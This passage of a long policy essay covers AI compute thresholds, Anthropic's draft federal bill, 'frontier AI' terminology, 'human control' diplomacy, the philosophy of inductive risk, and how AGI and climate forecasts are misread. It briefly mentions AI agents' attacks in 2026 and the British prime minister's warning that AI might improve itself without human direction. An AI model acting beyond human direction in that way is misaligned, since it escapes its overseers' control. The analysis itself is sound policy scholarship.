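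This is a fair account of what they proposed, and it answers the complaint that the number is crude. It is a good defence if the threshold catches too many models, because closer tests can clear the harmless ones. It is much weaker if the threshold misses dangerous models, because nobody runs the closer tests on those, so the EU's power to designate models below its threshold matters more than the choice between 10^25 and 10^26.

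Updating the compute threshold has also been politically harder than the experts implied. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53 and had proposed 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He thought the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believed its training was more efficient. In June 2026, Constantin reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the company had published frameworks for federal policy.

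Anthropic then turned its ideas into a draft federal bill. Its head of federal affairs said the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see the framework as legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). After Politico published the draft in October, David Sacks objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", including start-ups (24/7 Wall St. (2026), *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). Cost gives his objection some support, because the 2023 paper estimated that 10^25 operations cost roughly $10 million, and chips have become cheaper since. Whether the bill would cover start-ups depends on how it defines a large developer.

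Safety advocates, by contrast, criticised the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A bill can therefore set a strict threshold but impose weak duties.

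The EU's 10^25 threshold appeared in a draft American law, but this is poor evidence that Congress was imitating Brussels. Anthropic had written the draft, and McCandlish explained the number by the company's own training data. Anthropic also had to track the threshold for the European market, so adopting it at home would require little extra work. Scholars use the term "Brussels effect" for companies following EU rules outside the EU.

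Kaplan's article was partly about finding a better measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies set limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its main training run. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks, including that the measure ignores the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A law based on loss alone would share one of the compute threshold's flaws.

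### What "frontier AI" came to mean

The 2023 paper also helped to spread the term "frontier AI", whose meaning has changed more than the number. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The organisers of the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park that November used the term for general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing models, as *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains. In SB 53, the term means a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

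Some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026, in the ordinary sense of the word, were not "frontier models" under Californian law. A legislator who hears that "frontier models" have new safety rules could easily assume the rules cover the best models on sale.

The term "frontier AI" probably spread between governments more through people than through official texts. In 2023 Britain renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Jade Leung, who was at OpenAI when she helped to lead the 2023 paper, became the institute's chief technology officer. The term also let officials plan for future systems without taking a position on AGI.

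### The Bletchley Declaration

At the summit, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which states that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Many officials had thought this idea eccentric a year earlier. The declaration gave no probability for such harm and imposed no binding duties.

The Bletchley Declaration came two days after Biden's executive order on AI. Governments had been preparing both for months, during the alarm that followed GPT-4 and the extinction statement. That shared alarm explains their similar concerns better than copying does.

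Governments then used different parts of the declaration. Bommasani and colleagues cite its call for a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach when they explain why rules should not burden small developers. Someone who wanted strict controls could quote its phrase about catastrophe. The text supported both positions, which probably made it easier to sign.

### "Human control" in 2026

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. An Axios headline called it a "super intelligence" dialogue. In November Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

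Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave a narrower version, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. In the headline, "SI", short for superintelligence, refers to ordinary military software, so the word had lost most of its meaning within a few months of entering diplomacy.

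On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026).

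Burnham spoke soon after the Shenzhen talks, but he may not have taken the phrase from them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had used it for a decade, and in an October 2023 governance initiative China had asked developers to keep AI under human control. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI agents' attacks in the summer of 2026 then gave every government a new reason to use the phrase. Those attacks and the earlier uses explain the similarity well enough. Burnham may also have chosen words Beijing already used because he wants China to sign, but there is no direct evidence of this.

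### Do shared words mean shared commitments?

The same words cover different promises, and a government could keep any one promise while breaking the others. Bessent's version requires a person to take part in a military decision. Burnham was worried about AI that improves itself, so his version would have to limit research inside companies. A state could satisfy China's version by closely controlling its AI companies, even if it kept building ever more powerful systems.

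The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was more useful because it named one decision and required people to make it. Even that promise is hard for a rival to verify. The phrase "human control" is vaguer when applied to a company's research, because an employee who approves changes to a model without understanding them is technically in control.

A shared commitment needs at least a named duty, someone who must carry it out, and a way for others to notice if they do not. The EU's rules have all three, but the Bletchley Declaration and the Shenzhen accounts have none in an enforceable form. Of the subjects proposed for the Manchester Compact, incident disclosure and independent checks are the easiest to turn into such duties, because other governments could see whether a report or an inspection had taken place.

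Shared terms can still help. Officials who have accepted that AI might cause catastrophe, or that people should control it, find it harder to dismiss the next proposal as science fiction, and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing is a practical step they can build on. But terms spread quickly partly because adopting them requires little. The compute threshold met far more resistance in California, where it came with duties for companies, than "catastrophic harm" did at Bletchley.

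Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). If the G20 adopts the compact Britain proposed, ministers could later present a British law as following an international standard.

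## What researchers owe the public when forecasts shape policy

Researchers suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations as an example in an appendix, and California and New York later wrote it into law. People who forecast AGI know that officials may likewise act on what they publish, and they can guess that most of their caveats will get lost. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about what researchers in this position owe the people affected.

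### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid moral judgements, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A company should want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

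Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) argues that scientists take such risks before they reach a conclusion. Its main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. A pathologist who counts every borderline tissue sample as cancerous makes dioxins look more dangerous and encourages strict rules, while one who counts them all as harmless does the reverse. Officials see the final cancer rate but not these decisions, so Douglas thinks scientists have to consider the predictable consequences of error themselves.

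Forecasting models contain many such decisions. In the AI 2027 timelines model, changing the assumed shape of one curve moved the date by about three years, and a senator who hears only the date cannot know this.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave others to decide what to accept. Rudner had already replied that anyone who announces a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is right. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, finds this reply weak and argues that scientists can report the hidden uncertainties along with the result. A pathologist, for example, could publish two cancer rates, one for each way of counting the borderline samples.

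Jeffrey's division of labour suits forecasts well, because one forecast reaches many people who face different consequences. A forecaster who thinks the chance of disaster is 2% might say 6% to be safe. If the official who hears it also demands less evidence because the disaster would be severe, they have counted its severity twice. But the division works only if forecasters publish their bounds. Douglas is right that forecasters who give a single date have made a choice on the public's behalf.

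### How sure a government needs to be

Suppose a needless rule would do society harm A, and a disaster the rule would have prevented would do harm L. If the probability of disaster is p, the expected harm is (1 − p) × A with the rule and p × L without it. The rule is worthwhile when p × L is larger, which happens when p is greater than A/(A + L). With A = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

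Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that range from 1% to 20% therefore cannot settle the question for a government, because some fall below the threshold and others above it. The threshold also depends on the rule, and the invented costs below illustrate how much the choice of rule matters.

| Kind of rule | Cost if needless (A) | Cost of a missed disaster (L) | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
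| Cheap, such as incident reporting | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Moderate, such as licensing | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Expensive, such as a long ban | 10 | 20 | 33% |

A forecaster who says 1% and one who says 20% should both support the cheap rule and oppose the expensive one, so they disagree only about the moderate rule. The value of L can matter more than the difference between their forecasts. A longtermist who counts the loss of all future generations might set L at 2,000, which would make the ban worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. Expertise in AI gives nobody special authority to choose that number.

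The calculation also assumes the rule works. If it prevents the disaster only half the time, the threshold for the moderate rule rises from 5% to about 9%. The harm from a needless rule may also include problems that legislators neglected while writing it. *AGI Hype*, a post on an online forum, argues that if governments write rules for AGI and it never arrives, the industry will profit from ordinary AI with few restrictions. This harm is real if the rules cover only hypothetical systems, but it is much smaller for rules on testing or transparency, which also apply to current models.

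The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. He compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who feared that cold weather would make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed for the official inquiry estimated the rate at about 1 in 100.

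A sceptic can object that this principle would forbid almost anything, since people can always imagine a big enough disaster. Price replies that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. That is a good answer to calls to drop the subject, such as the 2023 *Nature* editorial urging an end to talk of AI doomsday. But taking a risk seriously requires little effort, so the low bar for doing so justifies hearings and research much more easily than a ban.

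### Can a guess guide a government?

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor reject the first step of the calculation, because they think nobody has a usable value for p. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- Forecasters can use past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before.
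- They can use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no comparable theory covers AI companies and governments.
- They can rely on their own judgement, and their judgements differ enormously.

In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade each other and still disagreed widely. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of forecasting events such as elections and wars, put it at 0.38%. An AI expert at the 75th percentile put it at 12%, at least 100 times the figure from a superforecaster at the 25th.

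A forecaster's good record on other questions is not enough reason to believe them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second vastly exaggerates one-in-a-million risks. Yet one common scoring method would need roughly a hundred million forecasts to show which of them was better, and another would need about a trillion.

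They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a number drawn from someone's intuition does not provide one. Officials may also misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing her estimate of a 15% chance of doom as optimistic.

People who defend using AI risk forecasts in policy usually reply that governments already act on expert judgement. Price points out that the Challenger's engineers had no large trials to draw on, and that officials often have to use contested estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a strong reply to anyone who demands objective frequencies, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not. They accept forecasts of geopolitical events and object that extinction from AI is much further from anything people have experience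 of predicting. The Challenger's engineers had more relevant experience, because they had built the rocket parts they were worried about.

A better reply is that an official who rejects the moderate rule in the table because the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the probability were below 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked in a comment how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate, and it is hard to see how they could. The political argument supports their objection to restrictions better, since it does not depend on the probability being low.

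They recommend that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. In the sum, A is zero or less for these policies, so any probability is high enough. This is sensible advice, but it does not address the hard cases, in which a rule is costly and the danger may be real.

Later surveys have produced more numbers without fixing the problem. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, showing them each other's reasons between rounds. Assuming current trends continue, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

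The survey's definition of a catastrophe included events far short of extinction, such as more than a million deaths or financial losses of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", while the abstract gives the 10% figure. The abstract defines a catastrophe, so a careful reader would not mistake it for extinction, but a hurried reader could easily take the percentages for measurements.

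Officials can also plan for AGI without agreeing on how likely it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares AGI with a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first settling its probability. The report suggests setting triggers for a review, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects by themselves. This kind of planning costs little enough to avoid most of the dispute over probability. But a government deciding whether to introduce licensing needs at least a rough idea of the odds.

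### Expecting too little

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on why forecasters might exaggerate, noting that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI forecasters. Recent results suggest that underestimates deserve as much attention. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

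Todd was bullish about AI, yet it progressed faster than he expected. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

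Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the results suit his public argument in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, apart from a large underestimate of hacking skills. Todd also thinks he may have been too optimistic in expecting the leading companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or GDP. They mainly underestimated what AI can do, and that error matters more to an official in charge of cyber defence than to one planning unemployment benefits.

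These results weaken one piece of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, that anyone who gives weight to estimates of extinction risk should prefer the forecasting experts to the AI experts. On the questions that Todd could check, the forecasting experts did worse. This does not show that the 12% estimate of extinction is better than the 0.38% one, because a person who is wrong about mathematics tests can still be right about catastrophe.

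A forecaster who understates likely progress to appear sober is therefore not being neutral. Officials who trusted the median researcher's forecast for mathematics would have thought they had three decades to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor set underestimates aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Douglas, in a passage that Price quotes, explains why such burdens vary. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

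Both standards have a place in AI policy. Testing a new model is like running a check in an emergency room, since a false alarm wastes some time and money. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence would carry prison sentences, so it is reasonable to ask its supporters for something closer to a court's standard of proof.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts about AI can affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies then planned around it, because any firm that fell behind expected to lose to its rivals. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Predictions that AGI will arrive soon may work in a similar way, by attracting money and talented people to the companies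 trying to build it.

A warning can prevent the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. Few people then catch the virus if the forecaster says 90%, and many do if the forecaster says 10%. No single number can be right, but the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it.

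According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public forecasts of the economy could not generally be accurate, because people would react to them. In 1954 Franco Modigliani and others proved that a forecast can influence events and still match them, though such a forecast may not be desirable.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of China starting a crash programme to build AGI is 20% plus three quarters of whatever probability American forecasters announce, because an announcement makes Washington speed up and Beijing respond. If the forecasters announce 20%, the true chance becomes 35%, so their forecast is too low. The only accurate forecast is 80%, since 20% plus three quarters of 80% is 80%. Forecasters who cared only about accuracy would announce 80%, and their announcement would account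 for 60 of those 80 percentage points.

Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 60% minus half of the announced probability, because warnings lead to precautions. Forecasters who announce 60% cut the true chance to 30% and look like alarmists. People who predict an AI race, by contrast, can gain a reputation for accuracy by helping to start one. A forecaster's record is therefore a poor measure of whether publishing the forecast did any good.

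Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting how outcomes depend on particular choices, such as how a different policy would change the expected date of AGI. Such forecasts would help officials much more than a single date, but they are harder to make for AI than for asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact assuming nobody diverts the asteroid. AI companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a useful product, so it is unclear what a forecast without precautions should leave out. Saeri and colleagues made a start by asking experts about two cases, current practice and practice with "pragmatic mitigations". The experts thought the precautions would help, but still gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

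### Who answers for a race?

In November 2024, members of the effective altruism movement argued about their own influence on AI policy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had just asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI, and Larks (2024) posted the news on the movement's forum in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. A user called sapphire replied, "And we contributed to this", and called the community careless and "self aggrandizing". Sapphire pointed out that many important people had read Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", but thought the groundwork had begun before him.

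Others disagreed. Michael Dickens thought the report was very bad but did not feel he had contributed to it. A user called akash asked whether the community had made Aschenbrenner write his chapter on China the way he did. Habryka answered that a "non-trivial fraction" of Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth came from the movement, and doubted Aschenbrenner would have written the essay without it. He said Aschenbrenner's mentors included Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

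Habryka's claim is plausible but covers only half of the accusation. The community contributed through Aschenbrenner only if the commission also took the idea from him, and no commissioner is known to have credited him. Karthik Tadepalli made a more concrete charge on the forum, arguing that American controls on chip exports to China were enough to start an arms race, and that anyone who supported them must find a race acceptable. This goes too far, because someone could support the controls to gain time for a slowdown. But the controls were an actual policy, and Habryka recalled people in the movement celebrating them as one of its great successes. If the movement did help to start a race, it more likely did so by supporting these controls than through an essay.

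Critics of the commission's proposal could have foreseen it. Fisher and Severini describe a 1993 paper for NASA in which Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, argued that superintelligent machines would offer such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Anyone who has since told governments that superintelligence is near and would be decisive has had good reason to expect some of them to race to build it.

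How much authors owe the public depends partly on what they asked for. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should stay ahead, so he is responsible for that argument as any advocate is. The people who taught or funded him did not choose his conclusion, and holding them fully responsible for it would make it risky to mentor anyone with independent views.

AI 2027 is a harder case. It opposed a race, yet Vance read it and still worried that China might not pause. Its writers could foresee this reaction, since a committee in the story faces the same choice. It would be unreasonable to ask researchers to keep quiet about a danger they believe in. But when they can foresee how readers will use a claim against their wishes, they ought to answer that use in the same text, as prominently as the claim. AI 2027's hopeful ending was a weak answer because it relies on luck.

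Narayanan and Kapoor hold policymakers responsible for misusing probabilities. They ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, but not to stop publishing. Holding an official responsible for ignoring a clearly stated range is fair, but it is less fair when the forecaster knows that officials will hear only the headline, because a legislator with a handful of staff cannot find an assumption within a model.

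### Forecasters who also recommend policies

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles that experts can play. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in how people use them. A science arbiter answers factual questions from officials. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy. An honest broker sets out the available options and their likely consequences so that officials can choose. Pielke saw nothing wrong with advocacy, but he criticised "stealth" advocates, who push for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

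Daniel Kokotajlo took on two of these roles within five minutes when he testified to the Senate in September 2026. He estimated when AI research would be automated, which is an arbiter's job, then asked Congress to limit the computing power that companies devote to it, which is advocacy. He was open about both. Combining them is risky because a forecaster who wants a policy has a reason to shade the forecast. The best evidence that Kokotajlo doesn't do this is that he moved his forecast for AGI later while he was warning the public about it.

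Douglas allows values an indirect role in science. They may affect how much evidence a scientist wants before accepting a claim, but they may not count as evidence. On this view, a forecaster may refuse to call AI safe without very strong proof. A forecaster who raises an estimate because a higher number would help a bill pass is treating a value as evidence, and the estimate is no longer a forecast.

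Critics of forecasts can also move between the roles. Narayanan and Kapoor begin as arbiters, assessing a method, and end by advising governments to reject restrictions on AI development. They are as open about their advice as Kokotajlo is about his, so neither side fits Pielke's description of a stealth advocate.

RAND's report comes closest to honest brokering. Sarma and colleagues endorse no particular forecast and explain what several views of AGI would imply for policy. But they also recommend more government money for independent testing of AI and name RAND among the organisations that do it. In 2023, another RAND scientist had circulated among congressional staff a detailed proposal for licensing AI developers. A senator can still use the report, but should not assume that everyone at RAND is neutral.

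Honest brokering is hard for one person, because someone who has spent years on a forecast will rarely present the alternatives well. Pielke thought groups of experts with different views usually do it better. AI 2027's published forecasts did some of this by showing the professional forecasters' later date for a superhuman coder beside Lifland's and Jurkovic's. An official who saw all three forecasts would have learned more about the uncertainty than one who saw only the title.

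## How to publish a forecast or scenario that others will retell

Most people who hear about a forecast never read it. They see a headline, a line in a briefing note or a sentence in a speech, so forecasters need to write for readers who will get only that much. Climate scientists have dealt with this problem longer than AI forecasters have, mainly because of a scenario called RCP8.5.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

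RCP8.5 is the highest of four paths for greenhouse gases that researchers prepared for climate models. The 8.5 is the extra heating, in watts per square metre, that the gases would cause by 2100. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a world with 12 billion people, slow technical progress, no climate policy and a huge increase in coal use. Climate modellers wanted a high case to study extreme warming, and it did not have to be likely for that purpose.

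Many people took RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario, as the future the world would get without climate policy. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who build such scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. They place RCP8.5 at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time. That does not mean there was a 10% chance of something worse, though it is easy to misread it that way. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that nobody designed the scenarios to be equally likely, so counting them does not give a probability.

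Riahi and colleagues, who created RCP8.5, may have contributed to the confusion by calling it "a relatively conservative business as usual case". In context, "conservative" described assumptions such as low incomes and slow efficiency gains, but quoted alone, the phrase sounds like a cautious guess about what will happen. Although there is no evidence that the phrase started the misreading, anyone who checked the source could have taken it as support.

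In *Emissions*, a January 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked people to stop presenting the worst-case climate scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year because clean energy had become cheaper and coal use had levelled off.

Defenders of RCP8.5 gave two different replies. One, from Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy, was that the scenario was accurate. Woodwell Climate's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* reports their finding that it matched total emissions since 2005 to within 1% and was the best guide up to mid-century under existing and announced policies. Their 2020 *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* called it "neither problematic nor misleading". Their evidence is a decent reason to use RCP8.5 when planning for 2050 but a weak one for 2100, because the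 scenario needs coal use to keep climbing for the whole century.

The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt argued that a high scenario is useful even if it is unlikely. In *BAU wow wow* (2020), he was happy to drop the term "business-as-usual" but did not think this would change much. In *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), he explained that too few models reached 3°C or 4°C of warming under lower scenarios for scientists to study those temperatures. Lower emissions could also cause similar damage if the climate is more sensitive than expected. But he accepted that consultants and banks had used climate projections "as if they were real predictions". Schmidt and the critics are both right, because a worst case can be useful for research even if it is a bad forecast.

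Scientists have since dropped the highest path as implausible and named the new scenarios after their emissions, such as "High", "Medium" and "Low" (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*). The medium scenario assumes that governments keep the policies they had in 2025. Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that "plausibility is a subjective judgment" and gave no probabilities, because scientists do not agree on how to estimate them. Leaving out probabilities is honest, but many readers will probably assume that "Medium" means "most likely".

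In May 2026 President Trump wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" (Eos, *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*, 2026). He treated a scenario as a failed prediction, though scientists had been planning for years to replace it.

Mistaking the worst case for the default also exaggerates progress. The new medium scenario leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, which is 1.7°C less than RCP8.5 but only 0.7°C less than the average no-policy scenario. Hausfather and colleagues think 0.7°C is the fairer measure of progress. An official who measured from RCP8.5 would credit policy and technology with more than twice that reduction.

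### What readers do with ranges and words

Forecasters often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, some also saw a range, and others saw the number with a note that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague note. The difference between the first two scores was small enough to be due to chance. Trust in the report's writers fell only among people who read the vague note.

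Another experiment compared eight ways of reporting unemployment. Printing a range beside the central figure made readers think the number was uncertain, without a significant loss of trust, while adding only the word "estimated" did not make them think so. The researchers then repeated the test with a national British sample and figures on immigration, a much more divisive subject. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted the figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

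The last experiment used a live article on the BBC News website and had 1,531 participants. Some read only that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, while others also read "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians who produced it about as much as the others did.

These results are encouraging, but they concern present facts, mostly from official sources, with narrow ranges. A forecast of when AGI will arrive might range from next year to after 2050, and readers could reasonably conclude that nobody knows. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a range, people judged the number about as uncertain as before, so readers may also miss the difference between a good estimate and a wild guess. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, concluded in its *Paper Summary* that expressing uncertainty in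 numbers to the public "is fine", which is fair for unemployment figures but goes beyond the evidence for AGI.

Readers often misjudge probabilities expressed only in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives such words fixed meanings, so "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues gave just over 200 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers seldom matched the official meanings. They were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones, and giving volunteers the IPCC's table of definitions helped only slightly. Printing the numbers beside the words in each sentence worked better, both in that experiment and in a later study by Budescu's team in 24 countries. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of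 Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises the 2009 experiment and Budescu's later work.

Because of this pull towards the middle, a forecaster who calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" and means 2% may leave readers thinking of a much larger number. Official bodies also define the same terms differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66% to 100% for the IPCC, 66% to 90% for EFSA and 60% to 90% for NATO. According to *Verbal probabilities*, many organisations still prefer words, partly to avoid looking more precise than they are. A numerical range solves that problem better because it shows how imprecise the estimate is.

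### Seven practices

The best-supported practice is to give a central estimate, a range, and the chance of being wrong, all in numbers. The other six practices rest mostly on cases and common sense.

Scenario writers should make clear in the title and first lines that they are telling a story, and say how likely they think it is. AI 2027 gave Kokotajlo's later median in its first footnote, but few people repeated it. Lifland told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, while specific ones can be useful even when they are unlikely. If a story has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who retell a scenario repeat a label placed at the top. Climate scientists have long called their results "projections" rather than predictions, but banks still treated them as predictions.

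Forecasters should define the event so that outsiders can check whether it has happened. The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" is much better than "AGI" because it describes a choice a company would make between its human software engineers and its coding AI. But companies may never face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess what they would choose. An event that an auditor could confirm would be better still.

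Authors should say which of their policy proposals depend on the predicted date. Hausfather and Peters similarly wrote in 2020 that the need to limit warming "does not depend on having a 5C counterpoint". This did not prevent Trump's post, but they could answer him with something they had written six years earlier.

They should also disclose their funding and any investments that would gain from the forecast. Disclosure is fair to readers but may not correct for bias. In a 2005 study, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount their advice enough. Disclosure therefore works best alongside a second forecast from someone with different interests.

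Forecasters who log their revisions should record the reason for each one when they make it. The AI Futures Project has published a dated history of its forecasts, in which Lifland's median for AGI moves from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 by December 2024, then back to 2035 by late 2025. Beside a change in mid-2024 he wrote, "I forget why I updated". The log makes it harder to accuse him of hiding his earlier views, but readers can't learn much from a change nobody can explain.

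Finally, authors should correct public misreadings quickly. When the AI Futures Project corrected the newspapers in January 2026, it also added a paragraph on uncertainty to AI 2027's foreword and changed its website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. That was nine months after publication, slow for news but much faster than the *Nature* commentary, which appeared more than eight years after the RCP8.5 paper. It is unknown whether such corrections change later coverage. Corrections can also mislead. National Emergency Briefing's *The IPCC has indicated extreme climate scenarios are no longer plausible*, a correction written for MPs, uses the false claim as its heading and calls it incorrect in the text below, so anyone who sees only the heading is misinformed.

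### A forecast, three retellings and a rewrite

Suppose a group publishes a forecast in December 2026 of when AI will run its own research. The numbers are invented.

| Period | Chance it first happens then | Chance it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 20% | 32% |
| 2029 | 11% | 43% |
| 2030 | 9% | 52% |
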